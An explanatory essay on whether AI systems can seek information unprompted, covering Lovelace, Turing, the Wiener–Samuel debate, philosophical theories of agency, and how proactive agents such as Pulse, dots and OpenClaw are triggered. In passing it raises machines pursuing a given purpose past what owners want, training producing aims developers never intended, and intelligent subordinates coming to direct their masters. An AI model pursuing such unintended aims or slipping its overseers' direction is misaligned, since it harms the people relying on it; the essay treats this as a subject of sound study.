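# Can AI systems seek information on their own initiative, or must a human will set them going?

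## The claim that a machine needs a human will behind it

An old argument about computers holds that a machine seeks information only when a person wants it to. The machine may search faster than people can and find facts that nobody knew, but the search still serves something a person already wanted. Ada Lovelace gave an early version of the argument in the 1840s, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel put it bluntly in 1960. AI systems now do research while their users sleep, and some of what they find answers questions that no user asked.

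In September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse, a feature of its chatbot ChatGPT. Each night ChatGPT researched topics it had picked from a user's past conversations, and the next morning it presented the results as short cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) quotes a student tester, Isaac Seiler, who had used ChatGPT the day before to plan his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The card he received advised him to plan around the dates when train tickets go on sale. Seiler thought this was several logical steps ahead of the conversation, and said it gave him train and commuting information he "would have never come across or looked for otherwise".

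Initiative here means starting an action, or choosing what to pursue, without being told to by someone else at that moment. Seiler had not told ChatGPT to look into trains, but OpenAI's engineers had built the nightly run, and the topic grew out of a conversation that Seiler began. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists what went into the choice of topics: saved memories, thumbs up or down on earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps such as a calendar, and news, including material adjacent to what the user had already explored. Most of these trace back to the user, but neither Seiler nor any engineer made the step from holidays to ticket sales. OpenAI has since announced Pulse's retirement and pointed its users to scheduled tasks, in which a person asks once for a daily briefing and the software then prepares one every morning. The user starts that process, but who chooses the topics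 is roughly unchanged.

AutoDiscovery, a tool from the research institute Ai2, takes even less direction about what to ask. The user supplies a dataset but no research question, and the tool generates hypotheses, designs and runs statistical tests on them, and returns a list of findings. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes its use by Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah who studied how academics edit AI-generated writing. Hazra had set out to compare their behaviour under human and AI conditions. AutoDiscovery found something she had not been looking for, that authors with doctorates edited AI-generated abstracts substantially more than authors with lower degrees. She later confirmed this independently. Hazra had still chosen the tool and the subject, so a defender of the old argument can point to a human will here too.

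### How an agent works

The program at the centre of such a system is a language model, which takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. The prompt can include a user's question, standing instructions from the company, and any documents relevant to the task. On its own, a language model stops computing when it finishes its output and does nothing until it receives another prompt.

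Developers enable a language model to do research by adding tools and an agent loop. The tools might include a search engine or a calendar, which the model can use by writing a request in a fixed format. The agent loop is an ordinary program that calls the model, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the prompt and repeats, until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. An "agent" is, at a minimum, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, though philosophers dispute whether more is needed.

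A search like the one Seiler benefited from might go as follows. A clock starts the program at night, though the trigger (the event that starts a run) could also be a user's message or a change in a sensor reading. The program puts notes from the user's conversations into a prompt, along with an instruction to find something useful. The model writes a query about public holidays in Taiwan. The program runs the search and pastes in the results, which include a remark that train tickets go on sale on fixed dates and sell out. The model then writes a second query, about the dates. No person wrote that query or a rule that leads from holidays to ticket sales.

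The disposition to write it came from training. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes them a little at a time, at first to improve the model at predicting text. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A system pursues an end goal for its own sake and adopts a subgoal because it helps to reach an end goal. Samuel described his famous checkers program in similar terms. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the program's overall goal was a position in which the opponent has no legal move, and it identified subgoals that would mark progress towards one. For the overnight agent, giving the user something useful serves as the end goal, and finding out when tickets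 go on sale is a subgoal.

In late 2026 agents built on this plan search the web, write and run software, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People run them singly and in large teams. The instructions can be very loose. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist and cofounder of the company AI21 Labs, gave Fortune (2026) an example of a low-stakes job that suits agents well: reading 10,000 websites overnight and doing something interesting with the results. Someone who gives that instruction decides when the agent starts and how widely it reads, but almost nothing about what it will find interesting.

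### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, and wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and that its role was to help people use what they already knew.

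Lovelace did think people might learn from the engine. Recasting mathematics in a form it could handle would give them a new understanding of the mathematics. They might also invent arbitrary laws for a series and have the engine compute numerical results they would not otherwise have thought to seek, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. She therefore accepted that a machine could produce something unexpected, but not that it could wonder about anything.

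A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew about, and that nothing in her evidence ruled out a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that did "think for itself", if such a machine is possible.

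Turing then considered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing wrote that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and he thought people suppose otherwise because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a number they had not tried.

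The reply that machines can surprise us is a weak answer to the claim that a machine needs a human will behind it. Dice surprise people too, and someone who cannot predict a program's output learns about the limits of prediction but not whether the program wants anything. Turing expected a similar objection, that the surprise came from a creative mental act in the observer and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act, which is fair but doesn't show that the machine wants anything. Surprise does show, however, that people can write a program's rules without already knowing what it will turn up.

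Turing's remarks on learning are a stronger challenge to Lovelace's dictum that a machine does only what people can command. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Its teacher would give it orders in a symbolic language and use rewards and punishments, signals that make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Some of the machine's working rules would come from the teacher's authority, but the machine might produce others itself by generalising from experience, such as a rule to drop a method once another has proved quicker. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and Turing thought this made Lovelace's dictum look odd. Anyone who has trained a language model is in that teacher's position, since they only partly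 understand what their training procedure has produced, even though they know the procedure in full.

Turing also offered an analogy that fits modern agents well. A person injects an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile below a certain size behaves the same way, because the disturbance caused by a neutron from outside dies out. Above that size, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile but that a few turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do that. He admitted that this was not an argument. Still, the analogy separates two things that Lovelace's remark treats as one, because even the large pile, as he describes it, needs a neutron from outside to start the disturbance, but that neutron has little to do with how large the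 disturbance becomes.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later, the dispute turned from originality to will in the journal *Science*. In May 1960, it published a warning by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener rejected this belief entirely and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

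Wiener's main example was Samuel's checkers program, developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program, Wiener explained, gives fixed weights to a few factors, such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and makes whichever move scores highest. A learning program stops now and then to review past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and plays on with those. After ten to twenty hours, the checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener granted that the list of factors was rigid, but he insisted that the machine showed originality in both its tactics and the detailed weighting behind its strategy.

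Wiener worried that a machine might finish its work long before people understood it, even if they could come to understand it in time. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot step in once a machine is running, Wiener warned, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is one they actually want. His warning assumes that a person supplies the purpose, and the factory in his example is dangerous even though it has no wants of its own.

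Samuel replied in the same journal on September 16. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of the reply, with some cuts. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and "does not possess a will"; except for occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He said the intentions it seems to show are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". To believe otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

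Samuel still held this view four years later. Burck (1964), in the Fortune magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel scoffed at the idea of a machine with a will of its own, even though he expected computers to become powerful. Samuel expected programs that rewrite their own rules, programs that write programs for other machines, and machines that design more powerful machines. Burck also repeated, in nearly the same words, a line from Samuel's 1960 reply, to the effect that a machine can do none of these things until someone has taught it how.

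Samuel's argument depends mostly on the phrase about subsidiary intentions, which lets him concede everything Wiener had observed. His program beat him using weights he never chose. But each weight served the aim of winning, which he had given the program, and came from learning routines he had written. Burck describes two of these routines, one for remembering past positions and how they turned out, the other for improving how the program appraised a position. Seiler's trains look much the same on this view. OpenAI wanted users to receive something useful, and the query about ticket dates was a subsidiary intention derived from that.

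It is doubtful that the query followed "rules specified by the programmer". Samuel could write down the rule by which his program changed its weights, and he had picked the kinds of factor it weighed. The developers of a language model specify a training procedure, but nobody specified whatever that procedure produced that now leads the model from holidays to ticket sales. A defender of Samuel's formula can answer that the training procedure is the rule. But a procedure can follow its specification exactly and still produce a system with aims that its developers did not intend and would not have approved. On this looser reading, a person may be the source only of the process that produced the machine's intentions, whereas Samuel's formula makes a person the source of the intentions themselves.

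Samuel's choice between magic and illusion also leaves out the possibility that people have wills and that their wills are mechanical. His contemporaries Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, held something close to this. In Burck's account, they argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and the rest depends on how they absorb their experiences. If they were right, anything that has aims normally gets them from outside itself. Philosophers still defend versions of Samuel's view against this reply.

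Samuel allowed an apparent exception. He told Burck that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of them. He put the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night, since too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. His denial was therefore partly a prediction about engineering. Burck illustrated the exception with machines whose connections change automatically as they learn, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Language models descend from that line of work, though they are nowhere near copies of a brain. The exception is much less remote than Samuel thought, whether or not any present system meets it.

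Samuel and Wiener were closer on the question of will than the tone of their exchange suggests. In comments drafted in March, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval a paper Wiener wrote at the start of the 1950s, which held that the dangers of the machine were not those of "an independent will and purpose" but of our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form. Samuel thought this conclusion still valid, and complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Yet Wiener never plainly retracted the earlier judgment in his 1960 article. He came closest in a comparison with slavery, where he remarked that masters want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman owners.

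Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about how reassuring it is that a machine has no will. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener thought a machine with no will of its own could still ruin its owner by doing what the owner asked.

### The argument in four steps

Lovelace, Samuel and the popular belief that Wiener attacked all bundle several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument has four premises:

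1. Starting: the system does nothing until someone sets it going.
2. Asking: a given goal settles what the system tries to find out.
3. Source: that goal comes from people, either directly or through design and training.
4. Ownership: a goal that comes from someone else is not the system's own.

If all four premises are true, then whenever a machine finds something out, the desire that led to the discovery was a person's. But ordinary cases show how each premise could be true while the others are false.

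Being set going by someone else, having a need that settles what one searches for, and getting one's goals from other people can each occur without the other two. A historian woken by a telephone call, who would otherwise have slept until noon, may spend the day in an archive following whatever catches her eye. The caller set her going but had no hand in what she looked for or why. A hungry bird's need for food settles what it searches for, but nobody set the bird going or gave it the need, which is surely its own. A woman whose parents raised her to want to be a doctor got her ambition from other people, but she gets up in the morning unprompted, the ambition leaves most of her questions open, and few would say it is not hers.

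Unlike the other claims, the ownership claim is a principle about what makes a goal someone's own, and it could be correct even if no machine had ever received a goal from anybody. If a chip fault left a machine running by itself and searching for prime numbers, the principle would not rule out that the goal was the machine's own, because no one gave it that goal.

The separation matters because a human will can be behind a search either when the search begins or much earlier, when the system was made. Someone who defends the argument by pointing to the user who typed a request is relying on the claim about starting. If a clock or a sensor sets off the agent instead, the defender can fall back on the claim about source, since people built the clock and trained the model. That defense works only if the claim about asking also holds, meaning that the goal people supplied settles what the agent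 looks up. Otherwise, human will explains why the agent exists but not why it asks the questions it does. Seiler's case is hard because "Find something useful for this user" is plainly a human goal, but it is far from clear that this goal settles that the agent should look up train tickets.

The premises also differ in how far evidence can settle them. People can build agents and watch them to check whether anything besides a person can set an agent going, and how far an instruction determines what it goes on to look for. Where a trained system's goals come from is partly a factual question about training. No experiment alone could establish whose goal it is, since two people might agree on every detail of how a machine came by a goal and still disagree about that.

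## What counts as an agent

Whether a machine can have a goal of its own depends partly on whether it can act. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a person who reaches for a bicycle or is pushed towards it by the wind. Only the reaching is an action, and something that acts is an agent. Philosophers disagree about what makes something an action, and some ordinary machines are agents under one definition but not under another.

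Four cases show how much the definitions differ. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by moving around it, checks for dust every so often, and switches itself off when the floor is clean. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A chatbot answers each message it receives and does nothing in between. In the fourth case, the same language model runs inside an agent loop, with a memory, a search engine and a clock that starts it every night, roughly like the system that looked into train tickets for Seiler.

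### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers start from what adult humans do on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson with establishing this standard conception, which treats intentional action as the basic kind of action and ties it closely to acting for a reason. Anscombe's test for intentional action was whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A woman walking to a station can answer that she wants to buy a ticket, but if she trips on the way, she can only explain what caused the fall.

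Davidson's work on causes led to what philosophers call the standard theory, which holds that a movement is an action if the person's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause and explain it. For example, a woman walks to the station because she wants a ticket and believes that the station sells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action lists Anscombe among the critics who think that any attempt to explain action in terms of simpler parts will fail. Others object that an account of mental states causing movements leaves out the person who acts.

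Davidson also assumed that agency is essentially intentional action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* point out. If so, a thing without beliefs and desires is not an agent of any kind, which rules out the bacterium and the vacuum cleaner. Language models are harder to rule out. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that chatbots are agents but concede that they are difficult to exclude if thinking consists of drawing inferences from internal representations of the world. In this respect, a model that has only read about rain is no worse off than a person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast. However, the standard theory also requires desires, and skill at inference is evidence only of beliefs.

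The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the question easier to test by asking what helps an observer understand and predict a thing's behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that he distinguished three levels at which to study it. An observer can examine its physical properties, work out how it is designed to operate, or attribute beliefs and desires to it, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer rarely knows its circuits or code, but can often anticipate a move by supposing that the computer wants to capture the queen. On this view, a thing has goals if attributing them to it helps an observer understand and predict what it does.

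Dung adopts a version of this test in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, and holds that useful attributions pick out objective patterns in behaviour. A pocket calculator fails because it does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state, and saying that it wants correct sums does not help predict what it will do. Bacteria pass because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli. Dung thinks large language models also pass, at least with the modest goal of predicting text accurately. The vacuum cleaner presumably passes too, although saying that it wants a clean floor adds little for someone who has read its manual.

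Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent by how its state changes, without reference to a mind. An agent must respond to stimuli by changing state (interactivity), be able to change state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to track. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies at a level that includes its timer and its learned map. A bacterium also qualifies, since its metabolism runs without prompting and it adjusts its sensitivity to a chemical as the background level changes. A chatbot that waits for each message fails the autonomy condition. It passes if it runs in a loop with a clock and a memory and the observer treats both as parts of the system.

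Floridi has since become more willing to attribute agency to chatbots. Barandiaran and Almendros report that he describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence", where agency means only an ability to do things and independence from outside control. They find this definition too broad because it gives no reason to distinguish an action from any other output.

### Individuals with something at stake

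Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a more demanding definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). After comparing definitions from AI, robotics and biology, they concluded that an agent is at least "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They drew three conditions from this phrase, which together define what they called minimal agency.

An agent must be an individual, and it must make itself one. A table, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to decide what belonged to it, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need an observer because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A robot's parts are mechanically connected, but they work as a whole only by the standards of its designer or an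 observer.

An agent must also be the source of what it does, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. Supplying the energy is the wrong test, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical influence fails too, because almost everything that happens to a diver in mid-air also happens to someone who has fallen off the cliff. The diver did something the other person did not: she changed the conditions under which she and her surroundings affect each other. The authors express this in three equations:

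```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q
```

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, so neither controls the other. The equation for p, the conditions that the agent can alter, is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes them for a limited time T. For example, when the diver pushes off with her legs, she changes her conditions from solid ground to free fall.

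The remaining condition is that the system acts according to a norm of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body but serve none of her goals, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother does have such a norm, since its own body makes warmth good for it, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten is not acting.

An agent is a network of processes that keep one another going and would each run down in isolation. It adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network running. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this definition. It must find food or fall apart, so things can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone is watching. The definition owes much to work on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts, but it also allows for agents that are not alive. Habits or patterns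 of brain activity might sustain themselves in a similar way. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a progression from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that systems "should not be treated as models of agency" if they only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a function that someone else has fixed. This excludes the vacuum cleaner. Barandiaran and Almendros also exclude chatbots, because people build and maintain the model, its training objective comes from outside, and it reacts to prompts. Memory and tools bring a chatbot closer to being the source of its actions, because it can then shape the inputs it later responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that the result is a genuine agent, since it neither sustains itself nor generates its own norms.

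Part of their evidence is weaker for agents than for chatbots. They point out that a language model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but a coding agent can run its program, find that a test fails and rewrite the code without anyone pointing out the error. The rest of their argument is unaffected, because the test still reflects a person's idea of working software and the agent continues to exist even if the code never runs.

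### Agency by degrees

All-or-nothing definitions of agency make it hard to describe how a vacuum cleaner differs from a research agent that runs overnight. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, so no single threshold defines it. They think insisting on one hinders the study of how chatbots affect friendships, work and institutions.

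Dung proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out or maintains certain states across many situations. At a higher level, it calculates the value of possible actions from their likely outcomes, instead of repeating whatever has paid off before.
- Autonomy: it starts behaving without anyone setting it off. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
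- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to act on its outputs.
- Planning: it has learned to value one outcome as a means to a later one.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this if a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Among systems that have some, one is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So neither the bacterium nor the chatbot is more of an agent than the other. The bacterium moves itself and needs nobody to carry out its decisions, while ChatGPT, as Dung notes, starts only when someone delivers a prompt. But the chatbot probably plans better, since training by reward typically teaches a system to take steps that lead to reward later. When the same model runs in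 a loop, a clock gives it more autonomy and tools give it more efficacy, although Dung reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without human help.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper updated July 2026) describes a profile of agency made up of seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and its options. It can have or acquire goals, form expectations about how valuable each option would be, and choose an option and start acting on it. It can plan a sequence of actions and monitor its progress, and it can learn when results differ from what it expected. The seventh, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control. Because actions rest on expectations that may prove wrong, Chai and Railton also regard every exercise of agency as a kind of experiment.

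They give the vacuum cleaner as an example of an agent with a low profile. They group it with the larva of a sponge, which cannot plan but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. They write that early versions of ChatGPT "only react to prompts". By contrast, an agent with tools that is asked to buy a cinema ticket might check showtimes and reviews and consider the user's tastes, though nobody told it to do any of these things.

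Chai and Railton observe that people still set the goals of most AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the taxi can only form subgoals and carry out plans. They treat this as a feature of current systems rather than part of the idea of agency, since humans and other natural agents form and modify their end goals.

Few of these authors judged all four cases, so some of the verdicts below come from applying their definitions.

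| Account | Robot vacuum | Bacterium | Chatbot that only answers | Agent in a loop with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No | No | Disputed: does it have beliefs and desires? | Disputed for the same reason |
| Intentional stance | Yes, though its design predicts it almost as well | Yes | Yes, with modest goals | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Yes | No: it changes only when prompted | Yes, if the clock and memory are parts of it |
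| Minimal agency | No: its norms come from designers | Yes | No | No, though it is closer to being the source of its actions |
| Dung's profile | Low: some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Low: some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Low: some goal-directedness and planning | Higher: adds autonomy, efficacy and longer plans |
| Chai and Railton's profile | Low | Low, probably below the vacuum | Low: it only reacts | Higher: it seeks information and plans |

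The classifications differ most sharply for the bacterium and the agent in a loop. Of these two, the minimal definition of agency includes only the bacterium, whereas someone who accepts the standard theory and credits language models with beliefs and desires would include only the agent in a loop.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

People may disagree so much about what counts as an agent because their verdicts depend more on who is judging than on the system. Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, defend a version of this view. They list four conditions for minimal agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that each condition can be checked only after someone has made a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

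One could draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether part of a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a scientist includes in the causal model. A fixed rule that links each input to an output looks adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. Goals are the hardest to settle, because one can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants the room at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. Research on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour gives this worry a mathematical basis, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

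But having to choose a frame does not make the choice arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues say it is. Speed is relative to a frame too, yet it is a fact that a train is moving relative to the platform. Abel and colleagues accept that some principle, such as how well each frame predicts or explains, might favour certain frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. The result about zero rewards is also less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns what an observer can infer by watching. Someone who blocks the vacuum cleaner's path to see whether it finds another way to the dust can rule out goals that watching alone would leave open.

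Defenders of minimal agency can add that a cell has a boundary that we discover rather than choose, because the cell consists of the processes that keep one another going. Their case is weaker on the source of an action, since Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the modeller whether to describe something as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as one more variable within it. The boundary argument also helps little with software, which does not produce a boundary around itself. The overnight agent only responds to prompts if we count just the language model, but it starts itself if we also count the clock and the loop. So for AI agents, Abel and colleagues are right that saying a system acts unprompted means little until someone specifies what the system includes.

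In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property of a system, and that it makes no sense without accountability. Being accountable means being open to praise or blame for what one does, or having a right or duty to do it. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any of these elements of accountability.

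Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents today whether they would blame the agent for a failure, consider it truly answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. By this standard the bacterium and the vacuum cleaner are not agents, and a language model, with or without tools, is an agent only for people who treat it as one. Timaite and Castelle also suspect a commercial motive, since companies can more easily shift blame for failures onto their software if the public comes to see it as an agent.

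Barandiaran and Almendros insist on answering the question by studying a system's structure and how it works, rather than by social convention. Dung adds that people's attributions of agency often follow superficial features such as physical appearance. A simpler objection is that bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone existed to hold them to account. The warning about blame still holds, because inspecting the software could not settle who should answer for an agent's mistakes. But whether a system looks up ticket dates unasked does not depend on whether anyone would have blamed it for failing to.

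### Whether it matters where a goal came from

On most of these accounts, where a goal came from doesn't matter. On the intentional stance, only the pattern of behaviour matters, and for Floridi and Sanders, only how a system's state changes. The standard theory requires a person's desires to cause her action, and a desire she got from her parents can do that as well as any other. Chai and Railton ask whether a system has goals or can acquire them, regardless of who supplied them. Timaite and Castelle point out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook also allows a system to be autonomous no matter who defined its goal, whereas the roboticist Tim Smithers reserved the word "autonomous" for behaviour that a system directs from within.

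Dung insists that agency could come from evolution, human design or some other source, but he also holds that a highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. The origin of a system's goals therefore affects how much of an agent it is, but not whether it is one.

Origin matters most in the definition of minimal agency, which requires norms to arise from what the system needs to keep itself going. (The philosopher Elena Popa gives origin a very different role, arguing that human goals are part of what agency in AI consists of.) Even so, Barandiaran and colleagues allow social norms to come from other people, as long as the individual internalises them, acts on them, and is affected by success or failure. If that is enough for a person, a trained model's goals are not disqualified just because people supplied them. It is harder to say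 whether anything about the model depends on achieving them.

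## What sets an action going, in people and in machines

Wherever an agent's goals come from, something has to set it acting on them. According to the starting step of the old argument, a machine always needs a person to do this. That claim fits a chatbot well, since a user types a question and the chatbot answers. It is harder to apply to an assistant that starts up at three in the morning to look through its user's email, and by late 2026 several companies were selling assistants roughly like this.

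Asking what set an action going can mean asking what triggered it, what decided its content, or what could have stopped it. A doorbell prompts a woman to get up, but she decides what to say to the visitor, and she could have stayed in her chair. The starting step concerns only the trigger. It is easy to mistake for a claim about content and stopping too, because the user of an ordinary chatbot sends the message, writes in it what to do, and can press the stop button.

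### From a typed message to a loop that never stops

The simplest trigger is a user's message. The model replies, then does nothing until another message arrives. Instead of waiting for a user, a program can send the model a stored instruction on a schedule. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, did this in early 2026. According to its documentation, by default a timer usually sent the model a fixed text every 30 minutes, formatted as a user's message. It contained instructions to follow a checklist if there was one, and to reply with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Unless a prompt mentions the timer, a model may have no way to tell such a message from one a person has just typed.

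The trigger can also be an event, such as a new email or a jump in a sensor reading. Another service reports the event by sending a short automatic message, called a webhook, to the agent's program. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, warns against letting these messages call the agent directly, since two events at once could start competing runs and a crash could lose an event. It recommends an inbox instead. One component writes each event to a stored list, and a background worker takes events from the list for the agent to handle. At the end of each run, the agent saves information about what happened for later runs. An always-on agent "spends most of its time asleep" and only seems to the user to be always on.

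A program can keep a model running in a loop without any outside event. Whenever the model stops, the program calls it again, with the model's last output in the prompt and perhaps a line telling it to carry on. Nous Research's agent Hermes comes close to this. According to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a user chooses a prompt and an interval of at least 60 seconds, and an idle session then wakes at that interval without a new message. If a developer removed the interval, the model would keep going until the money ran out or somebody shut the program down. Researchers have used loops like this to see what agents do when nobody gives them a task.

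### What proactive assistants do unasked

OpenAI launched Pulse, the feature that notified Seiler about train tickets, with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Users did not have to request each night's research, but they had to leave ChatGPT's memory on. Pulse could use their Gmail and Google Calendar only if they gave it access.

The scheduled tasks that replaced Pulse usually require more from the user. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of someone who asks to be told when a package is delivered, and ChatGPT then checks Gmail every hour. A task can also respond to an event, such as a new email, a message on the workplace chat service Slack, or activity on a proposed code change. Connecting the relevant app does not by itself create an event-triggered task. The user also describes the event and what ChatGPT should do about it, and reviews the result.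 These tasks can run up to 720 times a day for a single user.

ChatGPT's finance feature departs from this pattern. When a user connects a financial account, ChatGPT may create a weekly update by itself, and OpenAI explains why someone might receive an update they did not create. The user did link the account, and can pause or delete the task. But OpenAI guessed that its users would want a weekly update, and this user may never have wanted one.

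In September 2026 OpenAI went further with dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays the company's account that, between conversations, a dot uses read-only tools to look through its user's connected apps for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

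Users still give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own, as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains. In companies, an administrator may decide whether to allow dots. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default in eligible enterprise workspaces on November 18, 2026, unless an administrator opted out, and each member could then create one.

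OpenClaw users have less to do at the start. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, which describes the newer version of its timer, setting up the program creates a job named "Proactive check" that is already switched on and normally runs every 30 minutes. The owner can edit the job or permanently delete it. If the owner does neither, the agent wakes about 48 times a day because of a default setting the owner may never have thought about.

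Google describes its assistant, Gemini Spark, more cautiously. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says that users tell Spark their goals and when they want tasks done. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* reported at its launch that Spark was entirely opt-in and that users chose which apps it could connect to. Google writes that the tasks take "proactive action on your behalf, under your direction". This is fairly accurate, though it sounds contradictory, because the user gives the direction beforehand and is absent when the action starts.

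| System | What starts a run | What it does unasked | What someone had to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (retired) | A nightly schedule | Picked topics and researched them | Keep memory on; allow access to Gmail and Calendar separately |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks | An email, a Slack message or activity on code | Follows the user's standing instruction | Connect the app and create the task |
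| ChatGPT weekly finances update | A weekly schedule | Sends an update the user may never have requested | Connect a financial account |
| Dots | Background checks, as well as messages | Reads connected apps and looks for ways to help | Create the dot, connect apps, set goals and limits |
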